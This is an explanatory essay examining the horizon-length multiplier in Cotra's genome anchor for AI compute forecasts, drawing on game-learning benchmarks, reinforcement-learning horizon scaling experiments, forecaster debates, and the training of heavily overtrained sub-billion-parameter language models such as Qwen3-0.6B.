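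The near-zero scores of early 2026 therefore understated how well models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) also supports this. It converted five of the public games to text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people. A preview of the same model had scored 0.40% on the official test. The text versions weren't exact copies, and the official test uses harder games, but much of the difficulty seems to have been in the visual and spatial format.

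Results on other games are more mixed. In *AI GameStore* (2026), the best model reached 8.5% of the median human score across 100 games, though that was in February, before the summer's rapid progress. The later *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared agents with college students over repeated episodes. The best students scored higher in two of the games it discusses, and an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher in two others. After a bad episode, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which were more likely to repeat a strategy that already worked. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found that language agents designed to improve themselves made noisier and less lasting gains than people.

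### What the language models test

A language model that works out a game while playing it is learning in context, with its parameters fixed, much as AdA did. But AdA was trained to learn new tasks from repeated trials, while language models get most of their basic knowledge from next-token prediction. If that knowledge lets them learn a game in ten minutes, then training on very short samples has transferred to somewhat longer tasks, which is evidence against the need to train at the full horizon.

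It isn't clear how much of the success comes from transfer. ARC Prize doesn't describe how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Developers can train models on large numbers of interactive tasks, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that they could generate imitation games for this purpose. It reports that Gemini 3 used the correct numerical colour code while solving a puzzle from an earlier version of the test, although the prompt hadn't given the code. This suggests that such puzzles were well represented in its training data. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on thousands of similar games, the result would be closer to AdA's, which came from directly training a much smaller network on tasks that last minutes.

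The frontier results also don't show whether a small parameter count is enough. PaLM's training had already used about an eighth of Cotra's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the leading models of 2026 have almost certainly passed that total. Their success is compatible with her estimate for an ordinary network but isn't evidence about the genome-sized one. Smaller language models have done much worse. In the autumn of 2026, ARC Prize recorded 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small and 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The largest models also did badly in March, so size can't be the whole explanation.

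The closest match to Cotra's three billion parameters is *Game2Player* (2026), which trained models of roughly four and nine billion parameters on gameplay. Both gained more than 20 percentage points on GameWorld, a set of games and tasks absent from their training. This is encouraging evidence that models of modest size can transfer skills between games. It doesn't show that they learn a new game as fast as a person, because a model can also score higher by starting with more useful habits. The human standard is also high, since first-time players completed 77.1% of the GameWorld tasks.

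All of these tests are short. According to *VISTA* (2026), people had at most 30 minutes for each ARC-AGI-3 game and two minutes for each game in AI GameStore. Even Cotra's hour covers only about three and a half of the eight orders of magnitude in the genome anchor's horizon. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* left out chess and Go because people need long study to improve at them, so a handful of games would show little learning. An unfamiliar game as deep as chess or Go, played over months, would be a much closer test of the anchor.

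## Reinforcement learning with an adjustable horizon

The game-playing agents differ in size, design and training data, so their results can't isolate the effect of the horizon. In a more controlled experiment, Hilton and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only how far ahead the training algorithm counted rewards. The number of samples their models needed grew with the horizon, but less than proportionally, because part of that number didn't depend on the horizon.

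### Measuring performance in units of compute

Comparing training runs required a score that improves smoothly, as a language model's loss does. Game scores often improve unevenly. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge before it can average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to average 15 or 20. The scoring rules therefore make a plot of score against compute uneven.

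They solved this by using compute as the score. An agent's intrinsic performance is the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average game score. Suppose averaging 10 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP. Then every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, even if its own training used far more.

Measured this way, performance roughly followed a power law in three Procgen games (a set of simple video games that includes StarPilot), in a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and in a digit-labelling task:

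I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent takes in its environment. The other symbols are constants fitted to each environment. The first term on the right shrinks only if the model gets bigger, and the second only if training gets longer. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × E, so each compute budget has a best balance between model size and training length, and the best model size grows as a power of the budget.

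The exponent of that last relationship ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, which corresponds to an α from 1.5 down to 0.25 in Cotra's formula. Her own α of 0.8 is within that range. Hilton and colleagues caution against taking the individual exponents literally, partly because they couldn't tune a separate learning-rate schedule for every budget. They think careful measurement might give an exponent of about 0.5 everywhere, as it has for language models.

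### The digit-labelling task

In the digit task, the agent sees one handwritten digit per step and has to name it. It immediately gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next digit is random regardless of the answer, so the task's natural horizon is a single step. The researchers lengthened the horizon the algorithm used by making it credit each answer with later rewards as well as its own.

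The discount rate γ, set to 1 − 2/(h + 1), controlled the horizon h, which ranged from 1 to 256 steps. At h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and a reward 100 steps later counts nearly half as much as an immediate one. The networks had between about 60,000 and 30 million parameters, and each trained on about 34 million digits.

All of the extra credit is undeserved. If an agent mislabels a 7 and then gets the next ten digits right, the algorithm with a long horizon treats the mistake as a fairly good move. It has to average over many digits before these errors in credit cancel out.

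### Why the cost has two parts

The amount of averaging follows from how the noise grows:

1. For each answer, the algorithm adds the answer's own reward to the discounted later rewards. The later rewards don't depend on the answer, so they carry no information about it. The algorithm learns their average and subtracts it, which leaves only random variation.
2. Rewards at different steps are independent, so their variances add up. If V is the variance of one reward, the variance of the noise is V × (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …), or V × γ²/(1 − γ²).
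3. Substituting the formula for γ turns this into V/4 × (h + 1/h − 2). It is zero at h = 1 and about 63.5 × V at h = 256.
4. The algorithm estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters, from a batch of answers. The variance of this estimate has one part that is there even at h = 1, because digits and guesses vary, and another that comes from the noise in step 3.
5. Averaging over twice as many answers halves the variance. If the variance is twice as large, the algorithm therefore needs twice as many answers for an equally good estimate.

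The number of samples must then also be the sum of a fixed part and a part that grows with the horizon. Leaving out the small 1/h term,

samples needed = a + b × h

The values of a and b depend on the size of the model and on how well it has to perform.

Hilton and colleagues tested this by counting the digits each model needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts lay close to a straight line, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At very short horizons, the number of digits even fell as the horizon grew, which contradicts the derivation. Hilton and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, were the cause. The linear growth at longer horizons is therefore better established than the exact size of a, which depends more on the short-horizon runs.

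### When doubling the horizon doubles the cost

To see how much depends on the ratio of a to b, suppose a is one million samples and b is 10,000 samples per step of horizon.

| Horizon h | Samples needed | Increase if h doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1% |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 9% |
| 100 | 2 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 91% |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 99% |

The two parts are equal at a horizon of a/b, which is 100 steps here. The horizon hardly affects the amount of training needed when it is much shorter than this, but when it is much longer, doubling it nearly doubles that amount, as Cotra assumed.

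Even in that range, simple multiplication overestimates the total. Multiplying the number of samples needed at h = 1 by 10,000 would give about 10 billion, a hundred times too many. The overestimate approaches a factor of 1 + a/b as the horizon grows. With the invented numbers, the genome anchor's multiplier would fall from about 170 million to about 1.7 million. It would be close to 1 only if a/b were much larger than the horizon.

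The paper's fitted equations give a rough estimate of a/b for the digit task. For models of about 60,000 to a million parameters, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 multiplies the compute budget at which a given model size is best by only about two to five. This implies that a/b is between 65 and 200 steps, so the experiment covered mostly the flat part of the line and the beginning of the steep part. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in other tasks, so it would be a mistake to divide Cotra's multiplier by 100 based on this estimate.

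The horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the scaling law and had little effect on its exponent, which supports Cotra's decision to treat the horizon as a multiplier. The support is imperfect because the fitted exponent for the best model size fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, which would mean that a long horizon multiplies the compute by more for larger models. If the two fitted equations are extended to 750 million parameters, far beyond any model in the experiment, they differ by a factor of about 30 in compute. Hilton and colleagues attribute the fall to a measurement problem, since the larger models hadn't trained for long enough at long horizons. That explanation is reasonable, but longer runs would be needed to confirm it.

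When a reader asked whether the paper should raise or lower the long-horizon estimates, Hilton answered that it depends on what one expected beforehand. The fixed part lowers compute requirements compared with strict proportionality. But the experiment does not account for sparse rewards, so the requirements could be higher when both are considered. Hilton also thought the results somewhat supported the assumptions behind Cotra's neural network hypotheses, because the power law held in reinforcement learning and the multiplier varied a lot between environments. Giving those hypotheses more weight could move a forecast in either direction.

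### What training on single tokens can measure

Next-token prediction gives feedback after every token, so it corresponds to h = 1. At this horizon the noise term in the derivation is zero, so a training run measures only the fixed part of the training requirement. Trillions more tokens or more model sizes would make that measurement more precise, but estimating b requires training similar models on the same task with at least one longer horizon.

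More data can't always make up for a short horizon. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of agents that learn only from existing recordings, cut into segments of a fixed length. The best strategy and a worse one can look identical within every segment, even with unlimited recordings.

Imitation offers a partial way around b. A model that learns from complete demonstrations of a long task can compare each of its choices with the expert's, so it doesn't have to work out which choice led to success. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation with the same kind of loss that language models use. They proved that the number of demonstrations needn't grow with the length of the task if the total reward stays on a fixed scale and the set of strategies the model chooses from doesn't become more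 complex. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, imitators given the same number of demonstrations did no worse on longer versions of the task. Simplified tests on language generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

This matters for language models because some of their training text records how people carried out long tasks. But extending the horizon to years requires longer demonstrations, from people who can already do the tasks. Few documents record all the decisions behind a company's first five years, and a model trained only on accounts of the outcome has much less to imitate.

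### Dota 2 and harder kinds of feedback

Hilton and colleagues found that, to make the best use of compute, a model needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as a model of the same size needs on the digit task with h = 1. The exponents for the two environments were almost the same, so the gap was mostly in the coefficient, where Cotra's multiplier would appear. By comparison, earlier research on generative models found that small images need about 20 times as much training as language.

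They consider a longer horizon a plausible explanation, but it is probably not the whole one. If Dota 2 had the digit task's ratio of a to b, a factor of 2,000 would require a horizon of more than 100,000 steps, which is about an hour of play even at 30 steps a second. Either b is much larger relative to a in Dota 2, or much of the gap comes from other features of the game, such as the agent having to find useful strategies for itself and play against an opponent.

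The digit task leaves out most of what makes long tasks difficult. Its steps are independent, so a long horizon only makes learning harder. In most real tasks, actions change what happens later, and the later rewards contain information that the agent needs. An algorithm with a horizon of one step might never learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later, however many samples it had. Hilton and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the fixed part is small enough to ignore in any realistic task.

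The digit task also requires no exploration. An agent that guesses at random is right about one time in ten, so it gets useful feedback from the start. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, a task in which the agent must carry out one exact sequence of actions and gets no feedback along the way. With four possible actions, random guessing takes about a million attempts on average to find a sequence of 10 and about a trillion to find one of 20. The training required therefore grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, much faster than Cotra assumed. If a landmark confirmed the first ten steps, finding the sequence of 20 would take only about two million attempts. Real tasks are rarely this strict, but many give little feedback until the agent has done a lot correctly.

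Exponential growth isn't inevitable, even when the reward comes only at the end. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du and colleagues studied tasks with a limited number of situations and actions. They proved that if the total reward in an episode stays between 0 and 1, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal strategy in a number of episodes that grows only with powers of the logarithm of the episode length.

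This result is close to Cotra's own assumption that a longer horizon lengthens each sample without changing the number of samples, so it is not good evidence against the multiplier. If the number of episodes barely changes and each one is ten times as long, the agent takes about ten times as many steps. Training compute depends on the number of steps, as *Elastic Horizon* (2026) notes about agents built on language models. The proof also concerns an algorithm for small, fully listed sets of situations, so it doesn't establish that neural networks do as well.

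### Whether the multiplier exists at all

Jacob Cannell, who has written about AI forecasting and the efficiency of the brain, rejected the horizon multiplier outright in an online discussion. He argued that if horizon length mattered, researchers would already have seen the effect and included it in their scaling laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded AI Futures Project, replied that this was an appeal to authority and asked for an argument about the substance.

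Cannell's claim doesn't describe the research well. Formal guarantees in reinforcement learning have long included terms for the length of the task, and Hilton and colleagues measured a horizon effect directly. Park, Frans and colleagues found a larger one in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). They trained agents on recordings of simulated robots, with up to a billion steps per task, a thousand times more than usual. The tasks included moving several cubes in sequence, solving a button puzzle and walking a humanoid robot through a maze. None of the four standard methods they tested could do all the tasks, and scores often stopped improving long before the data ran out. Networks up to 35 times larger helped only somewhat.

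Park and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way many of these algorithms estimate the value of a situation. Those algorithms base each estimate on their own estimate for the next moment, so errors accumulate over a long task. To test this, the researchers built a simple combination lock in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the lock got longer, an algorithm that looked one step ahead got worse faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead, and a bigger network made little difference. On the robot tasks, methods that took longer steps or divided the task into subgoals scaled much better, although none mastered every task.

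This also supports a better argument that Cannell made in the same exchange. He allowed that the multiplier might stand for sparse rewards, but said that brains and advanced networks don't have to learn mainly from them, because both can use much denser signals, such as predicting what comes next. Park and colleagues likewise point out that errors don't build up in this way in next-token prediction. The horizon effect occurs with some training methods, and developers can respond by using others. How well that works for tasks lasting months is still an open question, and it can't be answered from the robot experiments.

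Cannell's other possibility was that the multiplier stands for meta-learning. Developers would then use meta-learning only where it saves compute, so it couldn't increase the compute needed to train transformative AI. This is right if there is another way to get the same abilities, but Cotra argued that there might not be one for a model that has to learn new subjects as efficiently as a person.

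He also argued that networks already match the primate visual system, and that the brain's other abilities probably need similar methods, because vision takes about a tenth of the brain's computation and the cortex is fairly uniform. Kokotajlo thought vision was a good example but wanted to see the calculation. Vision is weaker evidence about the horizon than it seems, because a network learning to recognise a cat can receive the right answer immediately, so its success mostly reflects the fixed part of the training compute.

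Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, questioned a different assumption, that long tasks must be harder than short ones. Longer tasks often give more chances to correct mistakes. A chess grandmaster may lose a one-minute game to someone they would beat easily at normal speed. A chief executive who is mediocre at judging job candidates can fire a bad hire and try again. A language model that works through a problem in many steps can do better than one that answers immediately.

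These examples are convincing about performance, but less so about how much compute training takes. A chance to recover makes a good final result more likely, but it doesn't necessarily help the algorithm identify which of many earlier decisions deserve the credit. In the hiring case it may do both, because watching someone work for a month gives feedback long before the company's annual results. The effective horizon for learning to hire would then be closer to a month than to several years.

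Gwern's best example is OpenAI's Dota system, which by Gwern's estimate had a credit-assignment horizon of about a minute. Yet it learned to take the whole team away from the main contest to fight the game's strongest monster, for an item that might help 20 minutes later. Skills learned with a fairly short horizon therefore produced behaviour with a much later benefit. The system may have learned to value having the item, so that the reward for the fight was no longer distant. Twenty minutes is still very short compared with the genome anchor's horizon.

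Gwern also complained that hardly anyone had studied how learning depends on the length of a task, and that few environments allow a clean test. Playing 1,000 games of noughts and crosses for one combined reward, for instance, shouldn't be much harder than playing a single game. The digit task is very close to this case. At its ratio of a to b, a horizon of 1,000 would take something like 5 to 15 times as many samples as a horizon of one, which suggests that the added difficulty is noticeable but far less than a thousandfold. Hilton replied that the paper was a small step towards the kind of study Gwern wanted.

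The most recent large scaling study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), did not take the next step. The Google DeepMind paper, from October, fitted scaling laws for StarPilot and for Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. The laws predicted the best model size well at ten times the compute used to fit them. In Craftax, an agent trained with 10^19 FLOP scored 54.0%, compared with an earlier best of 20.6%.

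But they never varied the horizon. They kept the discount rate at 0.999, equivalent to a horizon of about 2,000 steps in Hilton's formula, and collected experience in stretches of 16 steps. Their fitted constants therefore combine a and b × h into one number. The paper offers no evidence that the horizon is unimportant. It also shows that Cannell's test was a poor test, because researchers can publish a detailed scaling law without looking for a horizon effect.

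The study also complicates Cotra's formula. In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were giving up fighting enemies while they learned to enter the dungeon, which is more rewarding. During that change, extra experience helped more than extra capacity. They doubt that a single scaling law applies to every environment. Cotra used the same K and α for all tasks and left H to account for the differences between them. If K and α also vary, a gap like the one between Dota 2 and the digit task can't be treated as a measurement of the horizon.

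## Sub-billion-parameter language models trained on trillions of tokens

Next-token prediction gives feedback at every step, and developers have used it to train models of about the genome's size on trillions of tokens of text. Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba released in 2025, has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is at least 1,700 times as many samples as Cotra's formula requires, but about 1/26,000 of the experience that the genome anchor assumes. The gap in compute between the model and the anchor is larger, and more than half of it, in orders of magnitude, comes from factors other than horizon length.

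### From compute-optimal training to overtraining

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. For ordinary language models, the cost is roughly

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and computing the gradients takes about four more. Training is compute-optimal when N and D give the lowest possible loss for the compute budget.

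Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in the compute budget should go into a larger model. GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was far too little text. They recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

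This is close to Cotra's estimate for a model of the genome's size, if a sample is one token. For 750 million parameters, her formula gives about 21 billion samples and Hoffmann's rule gives 15 billion tokens.

Hoffmann's rule minimises training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model needs less compute each time it runs, and a small enough one fits on a phone. Developers therefore began overtraining small models, which means training them well past the compute-optimal number of tokens. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give Meta's Llama models as examples. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 13 times the recommended number of tokens and went much further with its successor. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues describe about 2,000 tokens per parameter as current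 practice when the compute needed to run the model matters.

The smallest models far exceed that. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) from Liquid AI, a company that builds models for phones and laptops, gives a total of 10 to 12 trillion tokens for the LFM2 family. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* and *LFM2.5-230M* give even higher totals for two later models. The table also includes the Chinese video company Bilibili's Index-1.9B, which the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes.

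| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 260 |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| LFM2-700M | 700 million | 10–12 trillion | 14,000–17,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |
| LFM2.5-230M | 230 million | 19 trillion | 83,000 |

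Smaller models generate text faster on users' phones. On a Samsung Galaxy S25, Liquid AI measured about 104 tokens per second from LFM2-700M and 34 from the 2.6-billion-parameter version.

### Qwen3-0.6B and the genome anchor

Qwen3-0.6B is the best model for a detailed comparison. LFM2-700M is slightly closer to 750 million parameters, but Liquid AI gives only a range for the number of tokens it was trained on and used a larger model to help train it from the start. The two newer Liquid models have less than half as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

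The figure of 36 trillion tokens is for the whole Qwen3 family, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that every model in the family was trained on the full amount. Training had three stages: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and finally hundreds of billions from long documents. The report doesn't list token counts for each model, but its wording makes it unlikely that the smallest was an exception.

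Multiplying 6 by 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens gives about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the reading speed Cotra assumed for GPT-3, roughly 3.2 tokens per second, 36 trillion tokens would take 360,000 subjective years to read. A person who reads at that speed for four hours a day over 20 years reads about 330 million tokens, around 100,000 times fewer than the model.

The genome anchor's stated median corresponds to about 9.5 billion years. The table separates the gap into its parts.

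| | Genome anchor | Qwen3-0.6B | Anchor's excess, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1.7 × 10^9 | 3.6 × 10^13 | −4.3 |
| Subjective seconds per sample | 1.7 × 10^8 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Total subjective years | 9.5 × 10^9 | 3.6 × 10^5 | 4.4 |
| FLOP per subjective second | 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 5.9 |
| Training FLOP | 3 × 10^33 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10.4 |

The first two rows add up to the third, and the third and fourth add up to the last, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, Qwen3-0.6B's larger number of samples makes up for about half of its shortfall in horizon, leaving a gap of 4.4 orders of magnitude in subjective time.

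The other 5.9 orders of magnitude exist because the genome anchor combines a small number of parameters with the compute needed to run a brain. An ordinary network of this size needs almost a million times less compute to run. Training such a network for the anchor's full 9.5 billion years would take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, with the same horizon and number of samples as the original estimate. The ratio of 3 × 10^33 to 1.3 × 10^23 therefore does not measure how much Cotra overestimated the horizon.

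(The gap in running cost is slightly larger on a strict comparison. Cotra's F counts only the FLOP needed to run the model, while the factor of 6 also includes the corrections. Without them, 5.9 becomes 6.4.)

A token is arguably too short to count as a sample, because the model predicts it from everything before it. For most of its training, Qwen3-0.6B read text in stretches of 4,096 tokens, or about 21 subjective minutes. Counting each stretch as one sample gives nearly nine billion samples, still about five times what the anchor's median implies. Each sample would be about 130,000 times shorter than the anchor's. The last stage of training used stretches of 32,768 tokens, or almost three subjective hours.

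This choice changes how the gap is split between the first two rows but leaves the total of 4.4 unchanged. A single token is the better choice because a longer stretch of text doesn't delay the feedback.

### What more tokens buy at a fixed size

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an equation for loss that separates the effect of size from the effect of data:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The constant is the loss that remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term falls only if the model gets larger, and the third only if it is trained on more tokens. This law is much like the one Hilton and colleagues later fitted to game-playing models.

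For 600 million parameters, the second term is 0.42 regardless of the amount of training text. The third term is 0.62 at the compute-optimal 12 billion tokens and about 0.07 at 36 trillion. Doubling the text lowers the loss by 0.11 at 12 billion tokens but by only about 0.01 at 36 trillion. These figures are rough because 36 trillion tokens is far outside the range of the fit, but at that point model size already limits performance much more than lack of data does.

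A developer might still accept such poor returns because a smaller model takes less compute to run. By the same equation, a model with about seven billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would reach the same loss with roughly a twentieth of the training compute. But it would take 12 times as much compute to run. Counting both training and use, the smaller model would by this estimate take less compute once users have run about nine trillion tokens through it. A phone may also be unable to run the larger model.

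Experiments show that the gains continue but shrink. Gadre and colleagues (2024) found that scaling laws still predict the loss of overtrained models, and Springer and colleagues cite this as evidence of consistent gains. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that each increase in compute improves the model less as the number of tokens per parameter rises.

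They also found that ten passes through a heavily filtered set of web pages gave better results than one pass through a less filtered set ten times as large, provided they adjusted a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Filtered sets of this kind contain only a few trillion tokens, so a training total in the tens of trillions may include many repeats. A repeated page is worth less than a new one, so Qwen3-0.6B's effective surplus of samples is smaller than its token count implies.

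Test scores give a better idea of what the model learned. The table shows results for base models, before any fine-tuning. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GSM8K has school maths word problems, MATH has competition maths problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU and GPQA.

| Base model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
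| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.5 | 41.6 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.8 | 59.6 | 32.4 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.6 | 75.4 | 43.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 87.8 | 54.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.6 | 93.4 | 61.6 | 49.5 |

Qwen3-0.6B does well for its size. GPT-3, with nearly 300 times as many parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU when the test came out in 2020.

Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5, but the first two rows don't isolate the effect of doubling the data. Qwen3 is also slightly larger, has a modified design, and was trained on a different mixture of text with more maths and code. Hoffmann's equation predicts that the extra tokens alone would lower the loss by little more than 0.01, so the 18-point gain on GSM8K probably comes more from the kind of text than the amount. Gemma-3-1B, a larger model from Google, scored only 2.2% on GSM8K in the same comparison, which also suggests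 that the training mixture matters a great deal.

Some of the improvement may not reflect greater skill, because developers often include instructions and answers in their training text. Bilibili's team ran a separate experiment to measure how much this inflates benchmark scores. The team credits small models' recent progress to better data as well as overtraining.

The Qwen3 rows are easier to interpret because every model was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters adds 20 points on MMLU and 28 on GSM8K. At this stage, a model's size limits its performance much more than the number of samples does, as the equation suggests. This gives some support to the idea that a model needs a certain number of samples for its size and gains little from any beyond that. We shouldn't expect a large surplus of one-token samples to make up for a shortage of long ones.

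### Whether overtraining makes a model harder to adapt

For short-horizon training to be enough for long tasks, a developer will probably still need to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples). Springer and colleagues found that overtraining can hinder fine-tuning.

The experiments used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers published copies from different points in training. The base model kept improving through 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions, and its overall results fell to about the level of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The decline appeared after roughly 2.5 trillion tokens.

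The published copies aren't perfectly comparable because they all come from one training run in which the size of the updates gradually decreased, and the earlier copies stopped at a different point in that schedule. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and completed the schedule each time. When they added random noise to the parameters, the same amount did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also erased more of what those models had learned before.

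Tuning the learning rate for each model helped in some cases. In others, the rate that worked best for the new task still damaged the model's general ability to predict text, and on two of the datasets even performance on the new task eventually got worse. A lower rate protects the old skills but can keep the model from learning the new task properly. Springer and colleagues also proved, for a simple two-layer linear network, that the damage is unavoidable if the new task is different enough and nothing limits the size of the changes.

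It is unclear how far this applies to Qwen3-0.6B. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 when the smaller model's decline began, so it might also have declined with more training. Qwen3-0.6B had 24 times as many tokens per parameter as the smaller model did at that point.

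Developers have kept training small models on more tokens despite this result. Liquid AI extended the training of its 350-million-parameter model from 10 to 28 trillion tokens, then added large-scale reinforcement learning, and describes the new model as an improvement. This is evidence that a heavily overtrained model can still learn from further training. It doesn't directly test the finding of Springer and colleagues, because Liquid AI increased both the text and the reinforcement learning. A version with 10 trillion tokens and the same later training might have done better or worse.

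If a developer fine-tunes an overtrained small model on long tasks and it learns little, the cause could be the short horizon of its earlier training, its size, or the fragility that Springer and colleagues describe. Repeating the fine-tuning on an earlier checkpoint of the same model would help to distinguish these causes.

### Distillation and the sample count

Larger models supplied part of what Qwen3-0.6B learned, but the comparison so far treats it as having learned only from 36 trillion pieces of feedback on human text.

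In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate another model, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. These probabilities can teach the student more per prediction than ordinary text does, because they also indicate which tokens would have been reasonable besides the one that came next. The LFM2 models learned from a short list of a teacher's most likely tokens during their main training, so their token counts are not directly comparable with those of a model trained only on plain text.

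The Qwen team used one larger model to extract text from PDF documents and another to clean it up, which added trillions of tokens. Other models generated trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code. After the main training, the smaller Qwen3 models were trained directly on the larger ones' outputs, learning to imitate their answers and match their token probabilities. The team reports that this worked better than putting a small model through the full four-stage process and took a tenth of the computing time. The benchmark scores above were measured before this last step, so they reflect the synthetic text but not the direct imitation.

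It isn't obvious how much of the teachers' compute to include in the total. Qwen3's largest model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so training it on the same text took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 37 times as much as the small model. Counting all of that toward one student would be excessive, because the same teacher serves several students and is also a product itself. But leaving it out entirely would understate the compute used to produce the finished small model, which took more than its own 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

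A student can also benefit from teachers its own size. Kim and colleagues trained eight 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They then distilled the group into one new model of the same size as each member. It kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best single model, and its loss was lower than the limit they projected for a single conventionally trained model of unlimited size on that data. A student distilled from a single teacher of its own size also outperformed that teacher, and neither experiment used new human text.

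*Strong Teacher Not Needed* (2026) found that teachers weaker than the student can also help, and that larger teachers aren't always better. In one comparison with 300 billion training tokens, students learned more from a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher than from an 8-billion-parameter one. So no simple correction, such as adding the teacher's tokens or compute to the student's, would work.

These results suggest that a few hundred million parameters can hold more than ordinary training puts into them, which makes the genome anchor's compact model somewhat more plausible. They also make the number of tokens a poor measure of the number of samples, because the original human text may have contained fewer useful samples than the token total implies, and each token with a teacher's probabilities attached may be worth several samples.

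A student model that imitates a teacher gets feedback at every token, so its horizon can be short even though the teacher may have learned from slower feedback. Qwen's flagship models went through reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with answers that a program could check, so the reward depended on a whole solution rather than on each word. The small models could then learn the resulting habits one token at a time. The compute needed for the longer horizon was used once, to train the teacher, and isn't counted in the student's training compute. That horizon was one problem, perhaps minutes or hours of subjective time, which is far shorter than five years. The same method could pass on a skill that a teacher learned over years, but only if such a teacher existed.

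### Two ways to interpret the small models

Qwen3-0.6B can be taken as evidence that immediate feedback is enough. It trained to predict text, with no samples that lasted for years, and it can answer exam questions, solve maths problems and write short programs. Cotra described a similar view in 2020, in which predicting what comes next accounts for nearly all the training compute, because it gives a model useful concepts that it can apply to many other tasks after a little fine-tuning. The effective horizon of the whole problem would then be short, even if some of the final tasks were long.

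The MATH results go a little beyond the under-a-minute tasks that Cotra credited to GPT-3, since a competition problem can take a person several minutes. A model that solves a third of these problems has learned to produce a sequence of steps that works as a whole, although its feedback came one token at a time. But its training text included worked solutions, many of which other models wrote as training data, so it could imitate the steps instead of discovering them.

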